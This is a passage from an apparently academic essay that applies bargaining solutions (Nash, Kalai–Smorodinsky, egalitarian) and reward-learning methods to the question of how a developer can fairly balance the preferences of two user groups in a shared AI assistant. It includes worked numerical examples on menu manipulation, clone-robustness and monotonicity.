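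Binmore also thinks that fairness requires comparisons, but he believes a society develops its standard for making them through its culture, not by discovering a correct one. If people face the same kind of problem for long enough, he argues, the standard adjusts until the fair outcome coincides with the Nash solution. In the example, the groups would come to regard two of A's units as equal to one of B's. If B's fallback then rose to 2.5, the fair outcome under the inherited standard would be (2.25, 3.63), at least until the standard adjusted again. Binmore's account fits institutions that change slowly better than assistants that developers replace every few months.

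Kalai arrived at comparisons differently. Anyone who accepts the conditions of his theorem on proportional solutions has to choose a ratio of gains, even if they started with no view about whose gains matter more.

Money might seem to provide a neutral unit. In *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, Shubik (1966) separates three questions: whether we can measure a person's utility, whether we can compare it with another person's, and whether the parties have money they can transfer. Suppose A would pay $1,000 for each unit of its utility, B would pay $3,000, and the value of an extra dollar to each group doesn't depend on how much money it has. The total value is then $15,000 for Q, $10,000 for P and $12,000 for R. If the groups can pay each other, all three bargaining solutions select Q and have B pay A $1,500, so each group gains $7,500.

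The solutions now agree, which is attractive, but the choice of model depends on wealth. If B's members were richer and would pay ten times as much, R would be worth $120,000 in total and Q $96,000. The groups would choose R, and B would pay A $60,000 in compensation. Users of a shared assistant have no practical way to make such payments. A developer who chose R based on willingness to pay, but did not arrange the payment, would be favoring the richer group.

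### How noise sets the unit of a learned reward

In the standard model for learning rewards from comparisons, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, a person chooses response *x* over response *y* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))),

where *r* is the reward. A difference of 1 corresponds to choosing the better response 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 3 to choosing it 95 percent of the time. The unit of reward therefore depends on how consistently people choose. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make this explicit by adding random noise of a fixed size to each person's utility for each response.

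But people can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to how much they care, and groups can also alter their figures deliberately. Suppose B's members prefer Q to P by 3 units and would normally choose it 95 percent of the time. If they hurry and choose it only 82 percent of the time, the learned difference is 1.5. If haste affects all their comparisons in the same way, all of B's learned rewards are half the correct size. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes don't change, provided the developer subtracts the fallback. The egalitarian outcome moves from (3.43, 3.43) to (1.85, 3.69) in the original units, so B benefits from hasty answers. This is a strong practical reason to prefer a scale-invariant rule when the developer has only comparison data.

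Scale invariance does not correct errors that distort some of a group's utility differences more than others, and such errors are likely when preferences are strong. Someone who prefers one response by 7 units will choose the other about once in 1,100 comparisons, and someone who prefers it by 10 units about once in 22,000. No realistic amount of data from one group would distinguish the two. A group with its safety at stake may choose the safe response every time, and its choices would then provide very little evidence of how much more it wants to avoid a disaster than a nuisance.

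Pooling people's answers makes this worse. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 percent of people prefer a new option to an existing one by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 percent strongly prefer the existing option. If the strong preference is 10 units, the new option lowers average utility by 2.3 units. But the majority chooses the new option 73 percent of the time and the minority almost never does, so the new option wins about 51 percent of all comparisons and a single reward model ranks it higher. This ranking stays the same however strong the minority's preference is, because the minority can't choose the existing option more than 100 percent of the time.

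Aouad and colleagues prove that when the features of the responses follow a normal distribution, the standard method learns a weighted average of people's preferences that gives more weight to people who choose inconsistently. Their alternative, the sign estimator, trains the reward model to predict only which response usually wins, ignoring the margin. The sign estimator recovers the average person's ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with "digital twins" of real users, who did not have to satisfy this symmetry assumption, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent.

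For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the sign estimator recovers the weights up to a positive multiple. That is enough for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, since they do not depend on the unit in which each group's reward is measured. A developer could apply the estimator to each group separately, measure each group's gains from a fallback, and then apply either solution. This would still require comparing members within each group, because a group's average reward depends on the unit used for each member. Aouad and colleagues in effect use the same unit for everyone by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

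The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is invariant to the scale of each group's utilities but not to the scale of each member's, as the earlier example with a divided group A shows. Half of A's members value Q at 8 and half at 4, and all of them value P at 10 and R at 0. If we double the utilities of the half that likes Q less, A's average becomes 15 for P and 8 for Q. A now appears to get 53 percent of its best possible gain from Q instead of 60 percent. The solution then raises the probability of P from 13 to 18 percent, and B's utility falls from 2.61 to 2.47.

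### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues want to avoid this dependence on scale. They point out that someone watching a person act can at best learn that person's reward function up to a choice of zero and unit. They object to adding rewards, and to earlier work that maximizes Nash or egalitarian welfare, because changing the zero or unit of a reward can change the result.

The objection is correct for Nash welfare if we multiply raw rewards, but not if we multiply gains over a fallback. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the raw version, defining Nash welfare as the product of two players' values without subtracting a fallback. One of its games has two good outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the players get (0, 0) if they fail to coordinate. A fair coin toss between the good outcomes gives the largest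 product of expected values, 4.5. Leaving out the fallback doesn't change the result here because failure is worth 0 to both players. It could change the result if we added a constant to one player's values, such as the constant Zhong and colleagues add to learned rewards.

Alamdari and colleagues replace utilities with ranks. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes no better, measured by volume in the polytope of occupancy measures. Changing the zero or unit of a person's reward does not change which policies they prefer, so it does not change the ranks. For mixtures of P, Q and R, the polytope is a triangle, so the ranks are ratios of areas. Q is at least as good for A as 60 percent of all mixtures, and at least as good for B as 75 percent.

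Their max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest rank. In the example, it selects about 93 percent Q and 7 percent P, worth (6.27, 2.80). Each group likes this mixture at least as much as 65 percent of all mixtures. Their version of the Borda count adds up the ranks and selects Q. They also prove that some policy is at least as good for each person as about 37 percent of all policies, however many people there are. The policy at the polytope's center of gravity always achieves this.

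In the experiments, an inspector could check at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse could be normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, so there were 243 possible states. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and the researchers gave people different scales, so that with five people one person's penalties could be up to 20 times another's. They averaged the results over ten random versions of the problem. The next table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare, which here is the geometric mean of people's returns after rescaling them so that each person's worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1.

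| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin on raw returns | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

When five people each cared about a different warehouse, the raw sum gave almost no weight to one of them, while the two volume-based rules treated everyone nearly equally. This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can ruin a rule that uses raw rewards. But Alamdari and colleagues did not test a rule that maximizes the product of gains or equalizes shares, so their results don't show that volumes work better than bargaining solutions. By definition, a policy that maximized the product of the rescaled returns would have had at least as much Nash welfare as any policy in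 the table.

Ranks also depend on how we count policies. If the assistant had a second way of declining to answer, worth the same as R to both groups, the policy space would contain more policies that A dislikes and B likes. Q would then rank higher for A and lower for B. The max-quantile outcome would move from (6.27, 2.80) to about (4.87, 3.19), but the three bargaining solutions would stay the same.

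A group can also get very little satisfaction from an option it ranks highly. Suppose ten groups each want a different model and get nothing from the other nine. An equal lottery over the ten models gives each group only 10 percent of its best possible gain, yet each group prefers it to 61 percent of all possible lotteries. For a language model the problem would be much worse, because nearly every possible policy produces gibberish. Any policy that wrote sensible English would rank close to the top for everyone, so each group would rank an assistant that suited A almost the same as one that suited B.

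## Irrelevant alternatives and control of the menu

Adding a second copy of model R leaves all three bargaining solutions unchanged, but adding a new model can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution even if nobody ever uses that model. Suppose the developer lists a model S, worth (0, 5), which declines every question on the subject and urges users to drop it.

The Nash solution stays at Q. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.52, 2.61) to Q, at (6, 3), because adding S raises B's best possible gain from 4 to 5, and Q now gives each group 60 percent of its best possible gain. The groups end up with Q for certain, so S never runs, but having S on the list still raises B's gain by 0.39 and lowers A's by 0.52.

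Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives rules this out. Let *V* and *W* be feasible sets with the same fallback *d*, and suppose *W* contains everything in *V*. The axiom says that

if *F*(*W*, *d*) is in *V*, then *F*(*V*, *d*) = *F*(*W*, *d*).

*W* is the feasible set with S on the menu, and *V* is the feasible set without it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks Q from *W*. Since Q is also in *V*, the axiom requires the solution to pick Q from *V* too, but the solution picks a mixture of Q and P.

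An option is irrelevant in this sense only if it has no part in the outcome the rule selects. The egalitarian solution satisfies the axiom, yet adding S to the menu moves it from (3.43, 3.43) to (3.75, 3.75), because the new outcome is a lottery between Q and S that was not available before. The Nash solution would also move if B valued S at more than 6, since some lottery between Q and S would then have a larger Nash product than Q.

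Arrow's condition of the same name, as Peitler and Schlag state it, requires that the choice from a given menu stay the same when people change their minds about options outside it. Nash's axiom, by contrast, is about changing the menu while preferences stay fixed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies Arrow's condition in this form if we count the fallback as part of the menu, because B's opinion of S has no effect until the developer lists S. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also tacitly assumed that removing options does not change how society ranks the rest. This assumption, which they call menu independence, is much closer to Nash's axiom.

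### What the axiom leaves open

Nash's axiom does not limit how much a developer can change the outcome by leaving out the option that the rule would have picked. If a developer who favors A trains a compromise worth (8, 2) instead of Q, that compromise becomes the Nash outcome. If the developer had trained both, the Nash solution would have picked Q, because its product is 18 and the other's is 16. If the developer trains no compromise, the groups get a coin toss between P and R, worth (5, 2).

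The next table compares the rules, with the egalitarian solution in its leximin version.

| Menu | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | (6, 3) | (6.52, 2.61) | (3.43, 3.43) |
| P, Q, R, S | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (3.75, 3.75) |
| P, Q | (6, 3) | (7.14, 2.14) | (6, 3) |
| P, R and the (8, 2) model | (8, 2) | (6.15, 2.46) | (3.2, 3.2) |
| P, R | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | (2.86, 2.86) |

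The best way for a developer to help A depends on the rule. Under the Nash solution, the developer can help A by choosing which compromise to build, and has no need to remove R. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, replacing Q with the (8, 2) model would hurt both groups, but removing R raises A's utility from 6.52 to 7.14, even though R isn't part of the chosen outcome. The Nash solution is more vulnerable to a developer who decides which compromises to build, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is more vulnerable to anyone who can add or remove extreme options.

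The choice of compromise can hurt B only so much, because with two groups and lotteries, both solutions give each group at least half of its best possible gain. As long as R stays on the menu, B gets at least 2, which is what it gets from the (8, 2) model. If the developer could also remove R, B would lose this protection. From a menu of P and a token compromise worth (9.5, 0.5), the Nash solution picks the compromise, and B gets only 0.5. Including each group's favorite on the menu therefore matters even under a rule that ignores the options it doesn't use.

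The developer can also change the fallback, which the axiom holds fixed. Raising B's fallback far enough moves the Nash outcome even if the menu stays the same.

### Whether forgone options matter

Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two people would settle on some outcome from a large set, they should be willing to agree in advance not to consider certain other outcomes. The axiom also makes agreements more stable. If the groups have settled on Q and the developer later withdraws a model they weren't using, neither group has grounds to reopen the deal.

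R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticized the axiom in 1957 for making a rule too insensitive to what is feasible, and later writers have often repeated the complaint. Suppose only two models are available, worth (12, 0) and (0, 6) to groups A and B. The Nash solution is a coin toss between them, worth (6, 3), so each group gives up half of its best possible gain. The developer then replaces B's model with Q, which is worth (6, 3). The axiom requires the groups to accept Q because it has the same value as the coin toss. A still gives up half of its best possible gain, but B gives up nothing because 3 is now the most it can get.

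The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move to (8, 2), where each group gets two-thirds of its best possible gain. It treats a group's concessions as grounds for a claim. When B could hope for 6, settling for 3 was a concession that gave A reason to make one in return. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects on similar grounds that Nash's axiom requires the same choice even when a smaller feasible set has shifted the balance between the parties, and it develops solutions that bridge the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

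Peitler uses each party's best possible outcome as an anchor for comparing utilities that have no common unit. If removing an option lowers someone's best outcome, that person's utilities have to be rescaled, which can change how the remaining options compare. His weakened independence axiom therefore applies only when everyone's best outcome stays the same. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy this weaker axiom, so with two groups an unused option can affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome only by changing the ideal point. *Redundancy of Additional Alternatives and Solutions to Bargaining Problems* (Lahiri, 1989) offers a different compromise between accepting and rejecting Nash's axiom, using a condition on added options. The proportional solution satisfies this condition, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a weaker version, and the Nash solution satisfies neither.

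Peitler and Schlag argue that a fair arbitrator sometimes needs information from options that are unavailable or that nobody will choose. One of their examples, from the economist David Pearce, concerns five children in a kindergarten. Four of them prefer *x* to *y* because they get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*. The fifth has a fatal illness, which *y* would cure. The four children's ranking of *x* and *y* doesn't show how little one more toy matters to them. We learn that by asking how they would rank an outcome in which they themselves died, although no such outcome is on the menu.

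In the other example, from Sen, a dinner guest may leave the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would take the same apple if there were a second one. The guest's preferences are sensible, even though they depend on an apple that the guest doesn't take. Peitler and Schlag think fairness may similarly depend on what else was possible.

They relax Arrow's assumptions in two ways, and each leads to a version of the relative utilitarian rule. One version rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the options on the menu. The other rescales them over every option possible in the setting, whether or not it is on the menu. Under the menu-based version, adding an option can change the ranking of the others only if somebody likes it more, or less, than everything else on the menu. Adding a model worth (5, 2) would not change the ranking, but adding S could, because B would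 like it best.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based version for bargaining, where they define the menu as the options that nobody would veto. They recommend the other version for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and need them to be consistent. A developer who revises a shared assistant every few months is in both positions, so their advice does not settle which version to use.

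### Padding the menu

The main practical objection to counting forgone options is that people can invent them. B never had much chance of getting S, since A gains nothing from it. If listing S gets B a better deal anyway, B has a reason to propose it and then to look for something more extreme. Describing an extreme model also takes far less work than training a good compromise.

Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose the menu contains P, Q, R and the (8, 2) model. Q scores 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 and the (8, 2) model scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.30, so the rule selects Q. If someone adds a model worth (0, 6), B's utilities for the other models are measured against a higher best outcome. Q's score falls to 1.10 and the (8, 2) model's to 1.13, so the rule now selects the (8, 2) model. Adding B's favorite model leaves B worse off, which gives A a reason to nominate it.

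Luce and Raiffa's example is persuasive because B's model was a real possibility that somebody took away. S is different. If B could have S without A's consent, S would belong in B's fallback. If B needs A's consent and A has no reason to give it, it is hard to see what B gives up by accepting Q. The same argument could be made about R, though, and about P in A's case. Using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution means accepting that such options can support a claim, so the developer has to decide which are real enough to count.

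### Who writes the options for an AI system

The people whose judgments shape an AI system rarely write the options they judge. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that Anthropic's crowdworkers could talk to language models about any topic, so the workers determined which questions entered the data. Language models typically wrote the answers that people compared for ChatGPT. If a model seldom writes the kind of answer that B prefers, B's members will have few chances to choose it.

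The opposite problem is that one answer can appear many times. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model tends to concentrate on a few answers to a question, so the same answer turns up in many paraphrases. The number of paraphrases often depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the answers as on what people want.

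Copying an answer in the training data can change the rewards from which a developer calculates utilities, even though copying a model on the menu doesn't change a bargaining solution. Standard reward learning in effect applies the Borda count. With enough data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to another answer drawn from the same data. That average depends on how often each of the other answers appears.

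Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, which focus on art, romance and food. They prefer art to romance 60 percent of the time, art to food 60 percent of the time, and romance to food 85 percent of the time. Romance wins 62.5 percent of its comparisons on average and art wins 60 percent, so romance ranks first. Now someone adds a close paraphrase of the art description, which wins half its comparisons with the original. Romance now has two comparisons that it usually loses, so its average falls to 55 percent. Art's average falls only to about 57 percent, so art ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

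In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced the requirement that copies of a candidate should not affect an election. Procaccia and colleagues extend it to near-copies and to reward learning. When an answer very similar to an existing one is added, the two should receive nearly equal rewards, and the other answers' rewards should barely change. They prove that the standard reward-learning method does not meet this requirement.

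Procaccia and colleagues also demonstrate the failure in a small experiment. They had the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average reward. When they added near-copies, art came first. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. They suggest that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so sharply by topic.

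Their remedy gives each answer *x* a weight *w*(*x*), equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to *x* than to any other answer in the data. The reward model *r* then minimizes

−Σ *w*(*x*) *w*(*y*) *p*(*x* ≻ *y*) log σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*x*) *r*(*x*)²,

where *p*(*x* ≻ *y*) is the share of comparisons in which people prefer *x* to *y*, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a difference in rewards into a probability, and λ sets a penalty on large rewards. For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the data contain answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) leaves the first two with 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and the original share the remaining 0.42, so together they count for little more than the original did alone.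 In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic about the same average reward with and without the copies.

Halpern and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance between answers and which reference space it uses. These choices could favor one side of a dispute. A standard measure of text similarity may rate an answer with a short warning as very close to the same answer without it, but the warning may be what A and B disagree about. Methods that work directly with pairwise comparisons don't avoid the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that maximal lotteries, the voting rule underlying Nash learning from human feedback, are unaffected by exact copies but can change when someone adds a near-copy.

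Learning a separate reward function for each group removes part of the problem. If everyone in a group had the same rewards and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons would recover those rewards however many copies the data contained. The distortion comes from averaging people who disagree, so copies can still affect the reward function learned for a group whose members have different rewards.

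### Limiting control of the menu

A developer could let each group nominate models. If A nominates P and B nominates R, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions guarantee each group half of its best possible gain. If A then nominates the (8, 2) compromise, B can respond with Q, which the Nash solution will pick. Under the Nash solution, a group's best strategy is often to find a compromise that the other side also likes, which is a good incentive. But a group of volunteers may not be able to train the models it nominates, so open nomination is fair only if the developer pays to train a reasonable number of models for each group.

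Open nomination also makes padding easy under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about preference reports that suggests what goes wrong. In the paper's setting, a procedure gives nobody a reason to misreport if and only if it in effect offers each participant a menu that depends only on the other participants' reports, then picks that participant's favorite from it. By nominating S, B improves its own menu, which is the kind of influence such a procedure would have to prevent.

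The developer could therefore require a model to pass a test before it counts towards anyone's best possible gain. A minimal test would exclude models that leave some group below its fallback. Rachmilevitch uses an axiom of this kind, "independence of non-individually-rational alternatives". This test wouldn't exclude S, which leaves A exactly at its fallback. Lotteries can also defeat the test. If S were worth (−1, 6), A would veto it, but a lottery between S and Q could still give B about 5.57 without taking A below 0, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give B 3.15 instead of 2.61. The developer therefore has to exclude the model before considering lotteries.

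A better test is whether the developer would run the model if every group consented. This would exclude a model that B proposed only to strengthen its claim, as well as models that are unsafe or too expensive to run. The test can't require every model to benefit every group, because P and R would both fail. The developer should also publish the test before nominations open and apply it to its own models. Otherwise, it could still control the menu by rejecting nominations.

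Padding would also stop working if the developer calculated best possible gains from a fixed reference set. If that set is P, Q and R, the ideal point stays at (10, 4) when S is added, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (6.52, 2.61). The rule then keeps the groups' gains in a fixed ratio of 10 to 4, which makes it one of Kalai's proportional solutions, so it also satisfies Nash's axiom.

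The result then depends on the reference set. If the best model for B in that set were worth only 2, the ratio would be 10 to 2 and B would get 1.58 from the original menu. Some settings have a natural reference point. Peitler and Schlag compare a monopolist that charges students $20 and adults $35 with one that charges everybody $30. The single price gives consumers a larger total surplus, $82,500 against $71,250. But as a share of what each group would get if the firm sold at cost, the students' surplus falls from 25 to about 6 percent under the single price, while the adults' rises from 25 to about 33 percent. With equal numbers of students and adults, Peitler and Schlag's rule for whole settings therefore favors separate prices.

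An AI assistant has no equivalent of selling at cost, since B can always imagine an assistant that favors B more. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each decision can justify almost any choice. A developer could reduce this freedom by training one reference model for each group, all on the same budget, before it knows how the groups rate the compromises. It would then replace those models only on a schedule announced in advance.

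## Whether a group can lose when AI becomes more capable

The set of available models grows as developers learn to train better ones, even if nobody adds options to influence the outcome. If every old model stays available, greater capability means a larger feasible set with the same fallback. Whether every group does at least as well with the larger set depends on the bargaining solution.

Suppose the developer adds a new compromise, worth (9, 2), alongside P, Q and R. Or suppose it finds a way to make free answers far more useful to A, and adds a model worth (20, 0).

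| Rule | P, Q and R | With the (9, 2) model | With the (20, 0) model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (7.5, 2.5) | (10, 2.14) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (6.82, 2.73) | (10.34, 2.07) |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (3.43, 3.43) | (3.43, 3.43) |

Under the Nash solution, B loses in both cases because A can now gain more for each unit B gives up. The marginal weights at Q, 1/6 for A and 1/3 for B, ruled out a move towards P. But moving towards the (9, 2) model gives A 3 units for every 1 that B loses. The weighted net gain is positive, 3/6 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the Nash solution moves in that direction.

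Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the (9, 2) model helps both groups. It leaves each group's best possible gain unchanged, so the line from the fallback to the ideal point is the same, but more of it lies inside the feasible set. The (20, 0) model doubles A's best possible gain, and each group then gets 52 percent of its best possible gain instead of 65 percent. A still gains more than before because its percentage is of a larger amount, but B gains less.

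The egalitarian outcome doesn't move, because both models add only outcomes at which A gains more than B.

### Monotonicity axioms

Let *S* and *T* be feasible sets with the same fallback *d*, where *T* contains everything in *S*. A monotonicity axiom requires that

*F*ᵢ(*S*, *d*) ≤ *F*ᵢ(*T*, *d*),

where *F*ᵢ is what the rule gives group *i*. The three versions differ only in when they apply: restricted monotonicity if the ideal point stays the same, individual monotonicity if the other groups' best possible utilities do, and strong monotonicity always.

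The (9, 2) model shows that the Nash solution violates even restricted monotonicity. With two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity, but B can still lose from the (20, 0) model because that model changes A's best possible utility. Only the egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity.

Under the other two solutions, a group can lose at most half of its gain when there are two groups and lotteries are allowed. Both solutions give each group at least half of its best possible gain, which can't shrink when the menu grows. The same limit applies to the total loss over many releases, so B will never get less than 2 as long as R stays on the menu, whatever the developer adds.

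### Four axioms that conflict

Any rule that is scale invariant, like Nash's, and also Pareto optimal and symmetric between the groups will sometimes make a group worse off when the set of possible agreements grows.

Suppose the feasible set is the unit square, where each group gets between 0 and 1. Pareto optimality and symmetry require the rule to pick (1, 1). The developer then trains models worth (1.25, 0) and (0, 5), and the feasible set becomes the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1.25, 0) and (0, 5). The triangle contains the square, and (1, 1) lies on its long edge, since 1/1.25 + 1/5 = 1.

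If we divide A's utilities by 1.25 and B's by 5, the triangle stays the same when the groups exchange places. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require the rule to pick (0.5, 0.5) from the rescaled triangle. By scale invariance, it must pick (0.625, 2.5) from the original one. A's utility falls from 1 to 0.625 even though everything that was feasible before is still feasible, so the rule violates strong monotonicity.

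The proof needs only weak Pareto optimality, which means that no feasible outcome is better for every group than the one chosen. With this version of Pareto optimality, any three of the four axioms are compatible.

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other three | Effect of adding the (20, 0) model |
|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | egalitarian | none |
| Strong monotonicity | Nash | (6, 3) becomes (10, 2.14) |
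| Symmetry | A gets all it can, B gets its fallback | (10, 0) becomes (20, 0) |
| Weak Pareto optimality | both groups always get the fallback | none |

Kıbrıs describes the rule in the third row as dictatorial. B always gets nothing under this rule, so progress can't make it worse off. Strong monotonicity is therefore not enough to make a rule fair.

Full Pareto optimality is incompatible with strong monotonicity, even without the other two axioms. The triangle also contains the rectangle whose top corner is (0.625, 2.5). The only Pareto optimal outcome in a rectangle is its top corner, so a Pareto optimal rule that never let a group lose would have to give A at least 1 and B at least 2.5 in the triangle, which is not feasible. The egalitarian solution avoids this conflict by leaving some gains unclaimed when the feasible set is a rectangle with unequal sides.

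Another option is to give the rule more information. Feldman (2006) proposes that each party's utility scale has a natural reference point, called "basis utility". We can then express each party's gain as a percentage of the distance from this point to the party's fallback. If A's fallback is 4 units above its reference point and B's is 2 units above, equal percentage gains give A two units for every one that B gets, which selects Q. Feldman finds that efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and monotonicity are compatible once these reference points are available. But the developer would have to find the reference points, and treating equal percentages as fair is itself a comparison between the groups.

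A developer could get much the same result by fixing a reference set of models, as in the earlier discussion of padding. If the reference set is P, Q and R, the groups' gains stay in a ratio of 10 to 4. The outcome is (6.82, 2.73) with the (9, 2) model and (6.98, 2.79) with the (20, 0) model, so both groups gain when either model is added.

### Whether a guarantee against losses is fair

Rachmilevitch summarizes Kalai's monotonicity axiom as the requirement that "no one should get hurt" when more options become available. One argument for the axiom is that a developer can much more easily get the groups to consent to further development if it can promise that none of them will be worse off.

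There is also a practical argument for strong monotonicity. Under the Nash solution, B loses 0.5 if the developer trains the (9, 2) model, so B's members might lobby for a ban or refuse to supply the comparisons that training requires. A strongly monotonic rule gives them no reason to obstruct the work, but it doesn't give them a reason to help either. Under the egalitarian solution, neither group gains from either new model, so even A would not pay to develop one.

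The main argument against the guarantee is how much the other group may have to give up. Suppose the developer adds a model worth (1,000, 2.9). The Nash solution selects it, so A's gain rises from 6 to 1,000 and B's falls from 3 to 2.9. Strong monotonicity forbids even this small loss. The egalitarian solution would use the new model only 0.4 percent of the time and R otherwise, which gives both groups about 4. For A, this is 0.4 percent of its best possible gain. A defender of the egalitarian solution can't dismiss the 996 units A gives up as an artifact of the scale, because the solution assumes that A's units and B's are comparable.

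It is also unclear whether B has a claim to keep what it had. B got 3 from the original menu partly because, with the models available, giving A more would have taken a lot from B. B still gains 2.5 over the fallback with the (9, 2) model, and it would be odd if A could never benefit from a better compromise because earlier models happened to lack one.

Consent doesn't necessarily require a guarantee either. Suppose nobody knows whether research will produce the (9, 2) model or one worth (5, 3.7), which would move the Nash outcome to (5.14, 3.6). If the two models are equally likely, A expects 6.32 and B expects 3.05, so both prefer the research to staying with Q. Both groups can therefore accept the Nash solution in advance, although one of them will lose. This argument fails if progress predictably favors the same group.

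Strong monotonicity is too demanding as a general requirement, but a group that expects repeated losses has a reasonable complaint. Keeping the gains in a fixed ratio is a better response than equalizing them if the ratio reflects what each group could reasonably hope for.

### Dividing a growing stock of resources

The conflict also arises when people divide goods rather than bargain over utilities. In *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988), Hervé Moulin and William Thomson prove that no method of dividing a stock of goods can always be Pareto optimal, benefit everyone when the stock grows, and leave each person at least as well off as an equal division would.

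For example, suppose A and B are fine-tuning separate models and share a supply of computing and annotation. A needs one unit of annotation for each unit of computing, while B needs only annotation. There are 4 units of annotation. If there is only 1 unit of computing, A can use only 1 unit of annotation, so Pareto optimality requires that B get at least 3.

Now the supply of computing grows to 3 units. An equal division would give A 1.5 units of computing and 2 of annotation, so A could use 1.5 units of each. To do at least as well as this, A must get at least 1.5 units of annotation, which leaves B with at most 2.5. B loses because A can now use annotation that would otherwise have gone to B. This argument does not rely on scale invariance, so comparing the groups' utilities would not prevent B's loss.

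In their other result, Moulin and Thomson drop the comparison with equal division and require instead that no person get more of *every* good than another. This condition, which sounds even milder, also conflicts with Pareto optimality and resource monotonicity.

The conflict can disappear if preferences have a simpler form. In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) study people whose utilities add up across goods. They cite resource monotonicity as a reason to prefer the competitive division to an egalitarian rule. In the competitive division, everyone gets the same budget and buys goods at prices that balance supply and demand. This division also maximizes the product of utilities when utilities are additive, so the Nash solution is resource monotonic in this setting.

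In the earlier example, two topics are worth 8 and 2 to A and 1 and 3 to B. The Nash solution gives A the first topic and B the second, for an outcome of (8, 3). Suppose the assistant then becomes capable of handling a third topic, worth 10 to A or 2 to B. The Nash solution now gives A the first topic and 85 percent of the third, and B gets the rest. The outcome is (16.5, 3.3), so both groups gain. New capabilities are therefore less risky when they add separate things for the groups to divide than when they change the terms of an existing compromise, as the (9, 2) model does.

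### When each agreement becomes the next fallback

A developer could also prevent losses by making each agreement the fallback for the next negotiation, so that no group has to accept less than it already has. But if the groups have settled on Q, it remains Pareto optimal after the developer adds the (9, 2) model, the (20, 0) model or both, so no agreement can improve on (6, 3) for both groups. The outcome therefore stays at Q, even when the (20, 0) model would let A get up to 20.

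The order in which models arrive then matters a great deal. If the developer had trained the (9, 2) model before Q, the Nash solution would have selected it over P and R. Once (9, 2) was the fallback, B could not have benefited from Q. A group that could influence the research schedule would therefore want its favorite compromise to be trained first.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't freeze in the same way, because it starts from a mixture of Q and P that both new models improve on. With (6.52, 2.61) as the fallback, the (20, 0) model leads to (7.17, 2.75), so B rises from 2.61 to 2.75 instead of falling to 2.07. After that, the agreement could change only if a new model or mixture were better for both groups than (7.17, 2.75).

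Kalai turned agreement in stages into an axiom, step-by-step negotiations:

*F*(*T*, *d*) = *F*(*T*, *F*(*S*, *d*)).

Under the axiom, settling *S* first should not change the outcome from *T*. In Rachmilevitch's formulation, this applies only if the interim agreement leaves room for all parties to gain. The axiom therefore doesn't apply once the groups have settled on Q, and it gives the developer no guidance when progress helps one group at the other's expense.

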